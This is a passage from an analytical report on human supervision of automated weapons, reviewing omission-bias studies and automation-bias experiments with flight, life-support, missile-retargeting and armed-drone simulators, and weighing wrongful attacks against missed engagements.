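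The escalation argument is harder to test. A battery that shoots down a neutral country's aircraft may bring that country into the war, and its leaders may not believe the shootdown was a mistake. The evidence from past shootdowns is mixed at best. After the USS Vincennes destroyed the Iranian airliner in July 1988, Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq later that month. A missed engagement can also escalate a conflict, because leaders face more pressure to retaliate when a missile kills hundreds of people than when a battery intercepts it. The escalation argument is therefore strongest in a crisis before any fighting, when most unknown aircraft belong to states that are not yet enemies.

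The last reason is that a wrongful attack can damage allies' trust. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew, the Royal Air Force's first losses of that war. Allied pilots might understandably avoid airspace covered by the battery after that, or their government might want a say in its settings. A defence that lets missiles through also loses trust, though perhaps more slowly, because those hit can blame the enemy's skill or bad luck, whereas an ally whose jet is shot down can blame only the battery's owner.

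All five reasons matter to some degree, but most depend on having time to wait and on the missed target being fairly harmless. They also concern outcomes, regardless of who or what caused them. Psychologists have studied a different asymmetry, between acts and failures to act that lead to the same outcome.

### How people judge harmful acts and omissions

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) ran the classic experiments in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*. In one scenario, John, a club tennis player, is due to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final and knows that Lendl is allergic to an ingredient in the restaurant's house dressing. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in others Lendl orders it himself and John keeps quiet. John's intention and Lendl's stomach ache are the same in every ending. Of 57 students who rated all the endings side by side, 37 (65%) rated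 silence as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and only one did the reverse. In a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or says nothing, the figure was 68%. Students who made a distinction rated the two an average of about 28 points apart on a 100-point scale.

This pattern is called *omission bias*. To check whether the students were just assuming worse intentions behind the act, Spranca and colleagues wrote a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it unprompted. Of 36 participants, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings. Ten of those 33 still thought the recommendation was more immoral, and none thought the silence was worse. That is about 30%, well below the original 65%, but the question format had also changed, so equal intentions may not explain the whole drop.

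Another experiment tested decisions. Participants considered an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage and a treatment that would prevent this but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Most people rated treatment, the less risky option, higher. But in 13% of comparisons, participants rated doing nothing higher, although it was riskier. When the researchers swapped the percentages, only 2% of comparisons favoured the riskier treatment. So a minority will accept a higher risk of harm to avoid causing it themselves. This is arguably the most relevant result for weapons, and the effect is much smaller than the effect on blame.

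Critics suspected that the asymmetry depended on showing people both versions together. To test this, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020, *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*) repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans recruited online, showing each person only one ending per story. People still judged the act more immoral than the omission, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and held the actor more responsible, by 0.40 to 0.53. A gap of 0.45 means that the average person judging the act is harsher than roughly two-thirds of those judging the omission.

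The best overall estimate is similar but much less certain. Yeung, Yay and Feldman, in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), pooled 21 samples from 13 articles and found an effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 (hardly noticeable) to 0.77 (large). The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions. Some signs suggested that journals had favoured positive results, though the effect survived most corrections for this. A preliminary analysis by Yeung, in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, found an effect of 0.80 from the same number of samples and articles, so the size evidently depends a good deal on the statistical method. I trust the direction of the effect much more than its size.

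### Why silence seems more innocent

People see an omission as causing less, which partly explains the difference. Of the 26 students who showed the bias in the tennis story and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said that John did more to cause the outcome when he recommended the dressing, and that this justified their ratings. When he stays silent, Lendl's own order is another obvious cause. A missed engagement always has another obvious cause too, because the enemy fired the missile.

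People also read more intention into acts. Jamison and colleagues found that participants rated the act higher than the omission on both causation and intention, by 0.21 to 0.58 standard deviations, and that those who saw more causation or intention also assigned more blame. This is a correlation, so people who already blame John may then describe him as the cause. However, participants expected slightly more regret after the omission, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that derives blame from regret.

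Finally, people tend to treat inaction as if no one had made a decision. Spranca and colleagues think this starts as a sensible rule, because most failures to act are due to ignorance or inattention, but that people then extend it to someone who considered acting and chose not to. Military writers generally reject the idea that inaction involves no decision. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) counts refraining from action, and delegating to someone else, as moral decisions.

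In one of the 1991 scenarios, a soldier who wants to avoid a difficult mission prevents a radio message from arriving. In one ending, the antenna already points the wrong way and he leaves it. In another, he is blocking the antenna with his body and doesn't move. Both are omissions, but 14 of 27 participants thought blocking the antenna was worse, because the misaligned antenna would have lost the message even if he had been somewhere else. A supervisor in veto mode is like the soldier with the misaligned antenna, because the weapon would have fired even if she had been absent. People who reason this way will judge her leniently, even though she was put there only to stop such shots.

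Omission bias is a poor general explanation of why wrongful attacks weigh more. It favors the same choice as the military reasons only in approval mode, where a wrongful attack requires the supervisor to act. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron tested scenarios that resemble veto mode, in which something changes unless a person acts. People still preferred inaction and reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that came from action. If supervisors share that preference, the bias will discourage wrongful attacks in approval mode but encourage them in veto mode.

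### A bias or a principle

Calling the asymmetry a bias assumes that it is a mistake. Spranca and colleagues defend this assumption with arguments from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who held that the definable differences between acts and omissions are morally trivial. There are many ways of not warning Lendl and only a few ways of recommending the dressing, but it is hard to see why the number of ways should matter. If intended consequences are what count, John is equally bad in both endings. Spranca and colleagues add that philosophers who disagree ultimately rely on intuitions about cases, and the experiments call those intuitions into question.

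Those who think killing is worse than letting die have a better case than this suggests. Philippa Foot and others argued that people have a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be helped. A person who kills no one respects everyone's claim not to be killed, but nobody can rescue everyone who needs it. And if killing were no worse than letting die, it would be permissible to kill one innocent person whenever this saved two, which very few people accept on reflection. Intuitions can mislead, but the view that only consequences matter also rests on an intuition, and it is unclear why that one should be trusted more.

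The two sides disagree less about weapons than one might expect. Even if doing harm is worse than allowing it, the supervisor has more responsibility than a bystander, because the force gave her the job of protecting the people behind her. In a preliminary poster, Yeung and colleagues suggested that omission bias weakens when the actor has high responsibility for the person harmed, and their published analysis also found some indication that role responsibility matters. The principle also doesn't excuse silence in veto mode, because switching the weapon on was already an act. It therefore supports giving extra weight to wrongful attacks in both modes, whereas omission bias depends on whether somebody pressed a button.

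### Blame for a strike under orders

In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle asked 199 people about a civilian case in which a repairman or repair robot in a coal mine could save four miners by diverting a train into a fifth. On a 100-point scale, average blame was 41.6 for diverting the train and 21.5 for leaving it alone, with no significant difference between human and robot. Participants blamed diverting the train more even though it meant three fewer deaths.

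*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) reports three surveys on a military version of this dilemma. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI had to choose between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which put a child's life at risk, and cancelling the strike. People tended to blame the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, contrary to the usual asymmetry. The likely reason is the chain of command, since the pilot's superiors had approved the strike and cancelling went against them.

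But cancelling an approved strike, much like a veto, also overturns a default. The result could therefore reflect respect for orders or dislike of whoever departs from the plan, and the two are hard to distinguish in a scenario where the plan was an order. Either way, the result is troubling for anyone who relies on a junior supervisor to stop a strike that the software has recommended and a commander wants.

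How responsible supervisors feel may differ from how much onlookers blame them. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw simulated drones with help from an AI that removed the worst options. They felt morally responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, which could include deliberately doing nothing. No real person was at risk, so the study cannot establish how a crew would feel after a shootdown. But it suggests that a supervisor given a two-second veto window would feel little responsibility for the result, and that feeling would be justified.

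### When the missed engagement is worse

Consider a warship with 200 people aboard and a track that may be an anti-ship missile. Suppose a missile that gets through has a 50% chance of killing 40 of them, or 20 on average. If the track is a friendly jet, firing kills two. Counting only deaths, the cost ratio is 2/20, or 0.1, and the crew should fire once they think there is a 9% chance that the track is hostile. The reasons that usually favor waiting now all favor firing, because the ship gets no second shot after the missile hits, as happened to the USS Stark in 1987, and the dead are the force's own people.

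One missed engagement may also lead to many, because a ship or battery that is out of action can't stop the next missile or protect whatever it was guarding. Anti-radiation missiles are designed to put air defences out of action, which makes the Army's preference for automatic mode against them easy to understand. Lewis raises self-defence as an open question, asking whether forces should treat autonomous weapons differently when those weapons are defending people.

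Crews have to decide how to weigh a wrongful attack against a missed one before they know what the target is. The Patriot battery in 2003 took the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, and another battery took a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Automatic mode is still the norm for both kinds of missile. A rule that is strict for aircraft and lenient for missiles protects a friendly pilot only if the software correctly labels her jet as an aircraft.

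Attention to wrongful attacks can also lead people to neglect missed ones. Kahn and colleagues think research on omission bias helps explain why policy on military AI concentrates on automation bias rather than on the rejection of correct advice. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, asks states to reduce automation bias through training. That is sensible for approval mode in crowded skies, but on the ship, a crew that has learned mainly to doubt its software may reject correct advice.

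Nuclear planners cannot accept either error, a difficulty they call the *always/never* problem. A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and never otherwise. A coded lock makes unauthorised use less likely, but it adds a way for an authorised launch to fail, for instance if an attack cuts the crew off from whoever holds the code. Letting local commanders hold the code removes that risk but makes unauthorised use more likely again. Better locks and communications can reduce both risks, as better sensitivity does for a radar, but at any given level of engineering somebody still has to trade one risk against the other. With nuclear weapons, both errors could do so much harm that any ratio between them is close to guesswork.

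### What a high cost ratio does to a supervisor

A high cost ratio requires more certainty, which takes time to acquire. Suppose an interceptor has to launch at least 20 seconds before impact. A supervisor is just over 50% sure that a track is hostile a minute before impact, but reaches the 91% needed at a ratio of 10 only 15 seconds before. At a ratio of 1 she fires with 40 seconds to spare, but at a ratio of 10 she never fires in time, so an instruction that sounds like a call for caution in effect forbids her to shoot. The force may want that on a quiet patrol. If it keeps the same instruction during a raid, it is choosing to let missiles through, perhaps without realizing it.

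Her own ratio may well be higher than the force's. If investigators look for someone to blame after every friendly-fire death, but blame the enemy when a missile gets through, she has good personal reasons to hold fire even when the force would want her to shoot. One participant in the brain-damage experiment chose inaction, the riskier option, for much the same reason, saying that they would be to blame for any damage from the treatment.

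In veto mode, a supervisor with the same fear has to act on it before the countdown ends, so hesitation makes the wrongful attack more likely.

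## Laboratory experiments that planted both errors

Laboratory experiments let researchers measure how often people go along with a machine's mistakes, because the researchers decide when the machine fails and know the right answer every time.

Most of these experiments follow the same plan. Participants monitor a set of instruments while also doing another task. An automated aid announces problems or tells them what to do, and it is nearly always right, but the researchers make it fail a few times. It either misses a problem, so that participants can make an error of omission, or gives a wrong instruction, so that they can make an error of commission. The instruments remain accurate throughout, so anyone who checks them properly can catch the failure. The better experiments also include a group that works without the aid.

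For a weapon in approval mode, the wrong instruction corresponds to a mistaken recommendation to fire, and the silent failure corresponds to the software not flagging a hostile aircraft. Few of these experiments include anything like veto mode.

### The 1999 flight experiment

The best-known example is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), and Skitka's report to NASA gives the details. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They mostly concentrated on keeping a moving target centred with a joystick. They also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. A gauge stayed red for only ten seconds.

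Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and named the button to press. It gave no announcement for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six. The averages per student were as follows:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
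| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 3.92 instructions followed (65%) | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 events | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

The engineer Mary Cummings, who has studied automation bias in the control of Tomahawk missiles, later summarised the experiment with the same three percentages, which follow from the averages in the NASA report. The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but those averages give 59%. Anyone who calculates the omission rate from the discussion will get 35% instead of 41%.

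Since each student had six chances to make each error, the 41% and the 65% are comparable. Only the omissions have a control group, but we can work out a rough baseline for the wrong instructions by subtraction. If the unaided students got 83.7 events right in total, including 71.9 of the routine ones and about 5.8 of the unannounced ones, they must have got practically all of the remaining six right. So those six events were easy, and the wrong instructions probably caused nearly all of the errors. Students differed a great deal. Nine of the 39 in the analysis followed all six wrong instructions, and one followed none.

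Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the gap between aided and unaided students as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. Over the whole session, however, the students with the aid did better. They gave about 11 more correct responses on routine events and about six fewer on the planted failures. The aid was therefore harmful only if a mistake on a planted failure was more than about 1.8 times as bad as one on a routine event. That could easily be true of a battery whose software handles ordinary traffic well but fails on a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

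The students followed the aid even though they underestimated it. They thought that it announced about 81% of events and gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both types, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their own errors. Still, in a more recent simulator study, army aviators' stated trust in automation also did not predict very well how they used it. A crew may therefore follow software that it says it distrusts.

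### Professional pilots

Pilots, who unlike undergraduates are trained to monitor their instruments, also made both errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline-type pilots who flew "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The simulated flights contained opportunities for both errors.

Experience did not protect the pilots from omissions, and if anything, the more experienced ones were more susceptible. Radiologists show a somewhat different pattern. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong recommendations from a decision aid made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms, and that the less experienced ones were more likely to follow the recommendations. This is possibly because novices lack the knowledge to contradict a wrong recommendation, while veterans have learned over years that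 the absence of an alert usually means nothing is wrong. If so, experience would reduce errors of commission and increase errors of omission, but the evidence for this is weak because the two professions were doing different tasks.

When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" cues that had not been there. Mosier and colleagues report that these were cues the pilots would have expected to see. A pilot who wrongly accepts a fire warning, for example, might later recall a second indication of fire. This should worry anyone who investigates a shootdown by interviewing the crew, since an operator may sincerely report having seen confirmation that the screen never displayed.

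### Why people follow a wrong instruction

Someone who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the instruments, or may have seen the contradiction and believed the machine anyway. The two cases would need different remedies, because making the instruments easier to see does little for someone who has already seen and dismissed them.

Skitka's scenario studies were designed to separate the two explanations. In one, 70 students imagined flying an airliner whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied in the reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average score was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, whether or not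 it was the computer. Averages were also close to zero in the car scenario and in a third scenario, about a nuclear reactor.

Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and discounting them. The written scenarios support this only indirectly, because they told students what both sources showed and how often each was right, and the students had nothing else to do. Students who weighed the two sources fairly under those conditions might not do so while operating a joystick with ten seconds to respond.

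The scenarios did reveal a preference for action. In the reactor story, students leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown (0.36) and towards the gauges when they pointed to one (−0.38). The preference was strongest when failing to shut down an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. Shutting down a reactor is the cautious choice, unlike giving a treatment that may itself cause brain damage, so this result need not contradict omission bias. A supervisor who fears an incoming missile may see firing as the cautious choice too. She could approve a wrong attack on weak evidence without especially trusting the software.

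Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, got closer to the cause by recording what people looked at. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. A quarter of them worked without an aid. For the rest, an aid named the fault whenever something broke, and they could check the diagnosis by clicking on individual tanks, valves and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, so the computer recorded everything each student checked.

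After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Seven of the 18 had not opened all the readings they needed, but the other 11 had and still accepted it.

Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who accepted the wrong diagnosis went through the readings at their usual speed. Manzey and his co-authors suspected that the second group had looked at the readings without taking them in, much as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and still pull out.

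A second experiment, with 88 students, tested this by stopping the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asking what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. He could not clearly explain why.

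Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings. Poor recall was much more common among those who had checked everything and still gone wrong, but these numbers are very small. Three of the four students who had "looked without seeing" said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. They may instead have taken in the low reading and then misremembered it to fit their decision, as the pilots seem to have done with their phantom cues. The unchanged timing in the first experiment favours inattention, but a questionnaire given after the decision can't entirely rule out misremembering.

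Either way, opening a reading is weak evidence of having checked it. Suppose an armed force requires its supervisors to open the flight plan before they approve a launch. A log showing that the supervisor opened it would rule out the first explanation above, but not the other two.

### Attention as the common cause

Researchers had mostly studied automation bias separately from *complacency*, which is insufficient monitoring of a machine that seems to be working. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and most kinds of automation bias both result from where people direct their attention. When a machine seems to be handling a task, people attend to something else, and how far they do so depends on the person, the situation and the machine. On this account, a supervisor who misses an unflagged aircraft and one who approves a bad recommendation have usually made the same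 mistake, which is to stop examining the raw information. Skitka had come to a similar view from the scenario studies.

The account fits the 2012 experiments fairly well, since withdrawn attention seems to explain 10 of the 11 errors in the second one. Manzey and colleagues also tried to show how attention declines over time. They expected two feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis would make checking seem less necessary, and since skipping a check usually does no harm, people would skip more of them. A failure would have a much stronger effect in the opposite direction.

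They found good evidence for the effect of a failure. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session, and all 88 received one at the end. Two of the 44 who had seen the early failure (4.5%) accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44 (20%). In the groups with longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings from then on, and the others opened 92%. Trust ratings dropped sharply among students who had seen the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but these students kept checking even after that.

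The evidence for growing carelessness is much weaker. If carelessness grows with each correct diagnosis, students who had seen 20 of them should have made more errors than students who had seen five. Among those with no earlier failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after 20. The difference is well within chance, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. An afternoon may be too short for carelessness to develop, so we can't infer from this experiment how carefully a crew would check software it had watched work for months.

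Students also skipped more of the necessary checks when checking took more effort. In the first experiment, they did nearly 98% of these checks for faults that needed only two readings, and 91% for faults that also required them to operate part of the system and watch what happened. The decline was steepest in the group working in approval mode, where the aid carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. This group also confirmed faster, after about 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 seconds for students who had to carry out the repair themselves, although all the aids supplied the same diagnosis.

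An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), using much the same simulator, included a version of veto mode in which the aid carried out its repair after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it. Operators with this aid spent *more* time checking its diagnoses than operators whose aid only gave advice. A likely reason is that they gained nothing by hurrying, since the repair would happen at the same moment whether or not they used the interval to check. In approval mode, anyone with other work to do is tempted to approve quickly because that finishes the job. Manzey and his co-authors point out that the two conditions in the 2002 study also differed in time pressure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the veto. It does suggest that a long veto window could produce better checking than an approval button, though a weapon with a window of a few seconds would not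 have this advantage.

### Aids that err mostly in one direction

All of these aids failed rarely. Other researchers have used aids that failed much more often, and varied whether most of the failures were false alarms or misses. Dixon and Wickens's *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) describes two experiments in which people flew a simulated drone from one point to the next, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems. The experiments built on earlier evidence that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

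If that is right, each kind of bad aid partly protects people against the mistake it makes most often. In the gauge-monitoring experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, participants overlooked an average of fewer than two of the 32 failures that their miss-prone aid did not announce. The students in the 1999 flight experiment had an aid that missed only six events, yet they overlooked an average of 2.44 of them. The tasks differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the aids. But it makes sense that people will watch the gauge themselves if they know their aid misses most failures, and won't if it hardly ever misses one.

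Software that misses fewer hostile aircraft may therefore produce a smaller improvement than its designers expect, because the supervisor catches a smaller share of the aircraft it still misses. The worked example assumes that she catches none of them, which looks reasonable for software that rarely misses hostile aircraft but pessimistic for software that often does.

False alarms gave less protection, since participants with the alarm-prone aid still went along with about a third of them. Checking every alarm takes effort, and an alarm puts pressure on people to respond that silence does not.

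Researchers are still studying how the direction of an aid's errors affects its users. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) examines this for an aid that helps people keep simulated drones from colliding. Operators also often supervise more than one machine, and there is some evidence that people who watch two drones of unequal reliability form one level of trust for both, instead of judging each on its own record. If air-defence crews do the same, a radar that raises many false alarms could make them doubt a better one beside it, and a good radar could make them trust a bad one too much.

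### How far these rates carry over

In experiments with closely related versions of the life-support simulator, the share of people who accepted a wrong diagnosis ranged from 20% to 75%. With that much variation even in the laboratory, the 65% from the flight experiment cannot be assumed to hold for an air-defence crew.

Part of the difficulty is that a person can experience a machine's first failure only once, and the 2012 results show that people supervise differently afterward. Researchers who study the first failure therefore get one observation per participant, so a group of 14 gives them only 14 yes-or-no answers. If they plant more failures, as Skitka and colleagues did, they get steadier averages, but most of the data come from people who have already had a chance to see the aid fail. The 12 planted failures in that experiment came about five and a half minutes apart on average, whereas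 a real crew might go a whole deployment without one.

The students also had little at stake. They took part for course credit or €70, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Soldiers might check more carefully because lives depend on it, or less carefully because they are frightened, tired and short of time. We can't tell from the experiments which effect would be larger.

The least realistic feature is probably the perfect instruments, which no air-defence crew has. When a transponder reply may be missing and a flight plan out of date, a wrong recommendation is harder to catch but also more reasonable to follow. A crew could therefore carry out more wrongful engagements than these error rates suggest while showing less bias than the students did.

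### What reduced each error

Skitka tested several remedies in a second flight experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Participants again had six opportunities for each error. On average, they missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions. The table gives the effect of each remedy, together with those from the pilot and life-support experiments.

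| Remedy | Wrong instructions or diagnoses followed | Unannounced events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching people about both errors and how to avoid them | 43%, against 64% with ordinary training | No effect |
| Telling people that they must verify every instruction | 55%, not a reliable reduction | No effect |
| Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction | No effect | No effect |
| Adding a second crew member | No effect | No effect |
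| Making pilots accountable for their performance | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Letting people see the aid fail early in the session | 4.5%, against 20% | Not tested |

The failure of the second crew member is the most surprising result, because many safety rules depend on a second person checking. The co-pilots in this experiment were also busy solving arithmetic problems, and each person may have left the checking to the other. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same result in their published article on crews.

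The evidence on accountability is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Pilots whom the researchers made accountable did no better than the rest. But pilots who said they *felt* accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Mosier and colleagues found this only when they reanalyzed the data, and it may just mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check things. Ordering a military supervisor to answer for her decisions may therefore not give her the sense of accountability that went with fewer errors.

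A *status display* describes the situation, while a *command display* tells the operator what to do. In an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), which Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. One aid showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended a response. Both helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the display. Performance fell further with the command display. Rovira and colleagues (2007) found similar results for simulated command-and-control decisions.

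Manzey and his co-authors found no such advantage in their own first experiment. The wrong diagnosis misled six of the 14 students whose aid only named the fault, seven of the 14 whose aid also listed the steps to take, and five of the 14 whose aid would carry out the repair. A moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. There is also little reason to expect status displays to help in this case, because the mistake was in the diagnosis, which all three aids displayed. Similarly, removing a "launch" recommendation from the battery's screen would leave the word "hostile" next to the friendly jet.

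A display could instead show how reliable the software currently is, for instance by lowering its stated confidence when a transponder does not reply. The scenario studies are somewhat encouraging because students who knew how reliable each source was mostly followed the better one. But the researchers supplied those reliability percentages, and the students could take them as true. A weapon's software would have to estimate its own reliability, and it might assign its highest confidence to the tracks it has misread.

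Showing people a real failure had the largest effect in the table and did not slow them significantly. The experiment was poorly suited to testing whether seeing a failure also makes people reject correct advice, because the students could always check the aid by opening the readings.

None of the remedies in the table reduced omissions, although both errors have the same root according to the attentional account. The reason may be that a wrong instruction at least gives people a cue to check, so those who have learned to be wary can look at the gauges each time one appears. An unannounced event gives no cue, so people can catch it only by watching everything, which the aid was meant to spare them. A supervisor in veto mode does get a cue, because the countdown shows her when the weapon is about to fire and at what. If the countdown leaves her enough time to look, training might therefore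 reduce her failures to stop a wrongful attack, even though it did not reduce the students' omissions.

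## Experiments with weapon controls and target identification

The students in the flight simulator had no weapons, but in the early 2000s engineers began running similar experiments with the controls of missiles and armed drones. They did so partly because US Navy operators would soon have to make a decision that nobody had faced before.

### Redirecting a missile in flight

The Tomahawk is a cruise missile with a range of about 1,000 miles. The Navy was designing a new version, the Tactical Tomahawk, that operators could redirect after launch, for instance towards an enemy missile launcher that had just revealed its position by transmitting. A single strike might have 128 missiles in the air, and someone would have to choose quickly which one to divert.

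In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain considered how much of the choice of missile to leave to software. They would let it rule out missiles with too little fuel or the wrong warhead, since this only requires fixed rules. Ranking the remaining missiles seemed riskier, because the best choice can depend on information the software doesn't have, such as an intelligence report that another target is about to appear.

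In one experiment, 64 engineering students chose which missile to redirect to a new target, using sheets of paper instead of a working system. Each sheet had a grid showing which missiles could still reach the target and how much time was left to redirect them. Every student solved one problem with only this grid and another with added circles that ranked the suitable missiles. For half of the students, the ranked problem came with intelligence that made the top-ranked missile the wrong choice.

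The students decided faster with the ranking, and they were no slower when it was wrong. Overall, the ranking did not significantly change how many answers were correct, but students with a wrong ranking did worse than students with a right one (p = 0.024).

Two problems weaken this last result. The intelligence gave students something extra to consider, so the problem may have been harder even without the ranking. The p-value also comes from McNemar's test, which is meant for paired answers, but each student used the ranking only once. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that they had not established cause and effect. As a precaution, they still left the ranking out of the next prototype, but they kept the filter.

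A student who followed bad advice and picked the top-ranked missile made an error of commission, but this would not have caused a wrongful engagement, because the target was a proper one whichever missile hit it. The likely harm is a missed engagement later, when that missile is no longer available for a more important target. A faulty filter could also cause a missed engagement by leaving out a missile that could have reached the target. The operator would see only an empty cell in the grid and have little reason to question it. Cummings and Guerlain did not test a faulty filter, so the experiment doesn't show that the filter they kept was safer than the ranking they dropped.

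### One supervisor and four armed drones

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, used a task closer to operating a real weapon. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking a list of 19 targets. Nine were serving air force officers or officer trainees. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13.

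Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. At the lowest level, the supervisor armed and fired every weapon and read the schedule from a table. The second level replaced the table with a visual timeline, and the third added software that highlighted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. At the highest level, the drones armed and fired on their own unless the supervisor cancelled within 30 seconds. This is veto mode, and none of the levels used approval mode.

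Sometimes headquarters removed a target from the list during a session and alerted the supervisor with a red message and a sound. If a drone attacked that target anyway, Mitchell and her co-authors counted an error of commission, whatever the level of automation. In veto mode, however, the supervisor's error was one of omission, failing to veto the attack, so the count is of wrongful engagements.

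| | Slower session | Busier session |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancelled targets attacked** | 1 of about 24 (4%) | 7 of about 36 (19%) |
| **Assigned targets missed** | 14 of 228 (6%) | 60 of 228 (26%) |

The figures of 24 and 36 are approximate because the number of opportunities depended partly on each supervisor's earlier actions. The second row is the sum of the number of supervisors who missed each target. A few difficult targets account for many of the misses, including one that accounts for nine of the 14 in the slower session.

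Both errors became more common in the busier session, whereas a greater readiness to fire would have led the supervisors to attack more cancelled targets but miss fewer assigned ones. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 3.3 to 1.5, while their threshold for firing hardly changed. These figures are rough, because they depend on only eight wrongful attacks and many targets were probably missed because a drone arrived or fired too late, not because a supervisor misjudged them. Still, they suggest that overload reduced the supervisors' sensitivity, and that a lighter workload could restore it but instructions to take more care could not.

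It is much harder to say whether veto mode made wrongful attacks more likely. The MIT report's opening summary warns that supervisors at the highest level of automation made more of them, but its conclusion says that the people who fired every weapon themselves made the most, and that the differences between levels were far from significant (p = 0.88). With three people at each level, the experiment had almost no chance of detecting a difference.

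The supervisors in veto mode also correctly cancelled an attack 13 times. In eight of those cases they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps than using the veto button. Mitchell and colleagues see this as evidence that the supervisors understood the situation and were not just reacting to a prompt. Supervisors in this mode also let drones fire on cancelled targets several times, which the researchers attribute to complacency.

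Veto mode had the best overall performance score, helped by the scoring rules. Attacking a cancelled target lost 45 points, and missing an assigned target of average value forfeited the 45 points it was worth, so the score weighted the two errors about equally. A force that considers a wrongful attack ten times as bad as a missed target would have deducted 450 points, and might have ranked the four levels differently. In an earlier drone experiment by Ruff and colleagues (2002), which the MIT team cites, the results favoured approval mode over both manual control and veto mode.

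In the MIT simulation, headquarters always announced the cancellation, so the experiment tested whether busy people act on a warning. That should be easier than noticing, without a warning, that the software has picked the wrong target.

### The West Point experiment

More recent experiments have mostly concerned target identification. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets an aircraft-recognition task and compared them with 702 civilians who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians came from Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024. Kahn and colleagues included only respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university, to make the group more like the cadets.

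Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds. In the five harder test rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden. After giving a first answer, participants normally received advice and could keep or change their answer.

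There were nine conditions. Eight of them combined three features of the advice:

- It came from an AI or a human analyst.
- The adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested.
- The advice was right or wrong.

In the ninth, no advice arrived and the participant could not revise the first answer.

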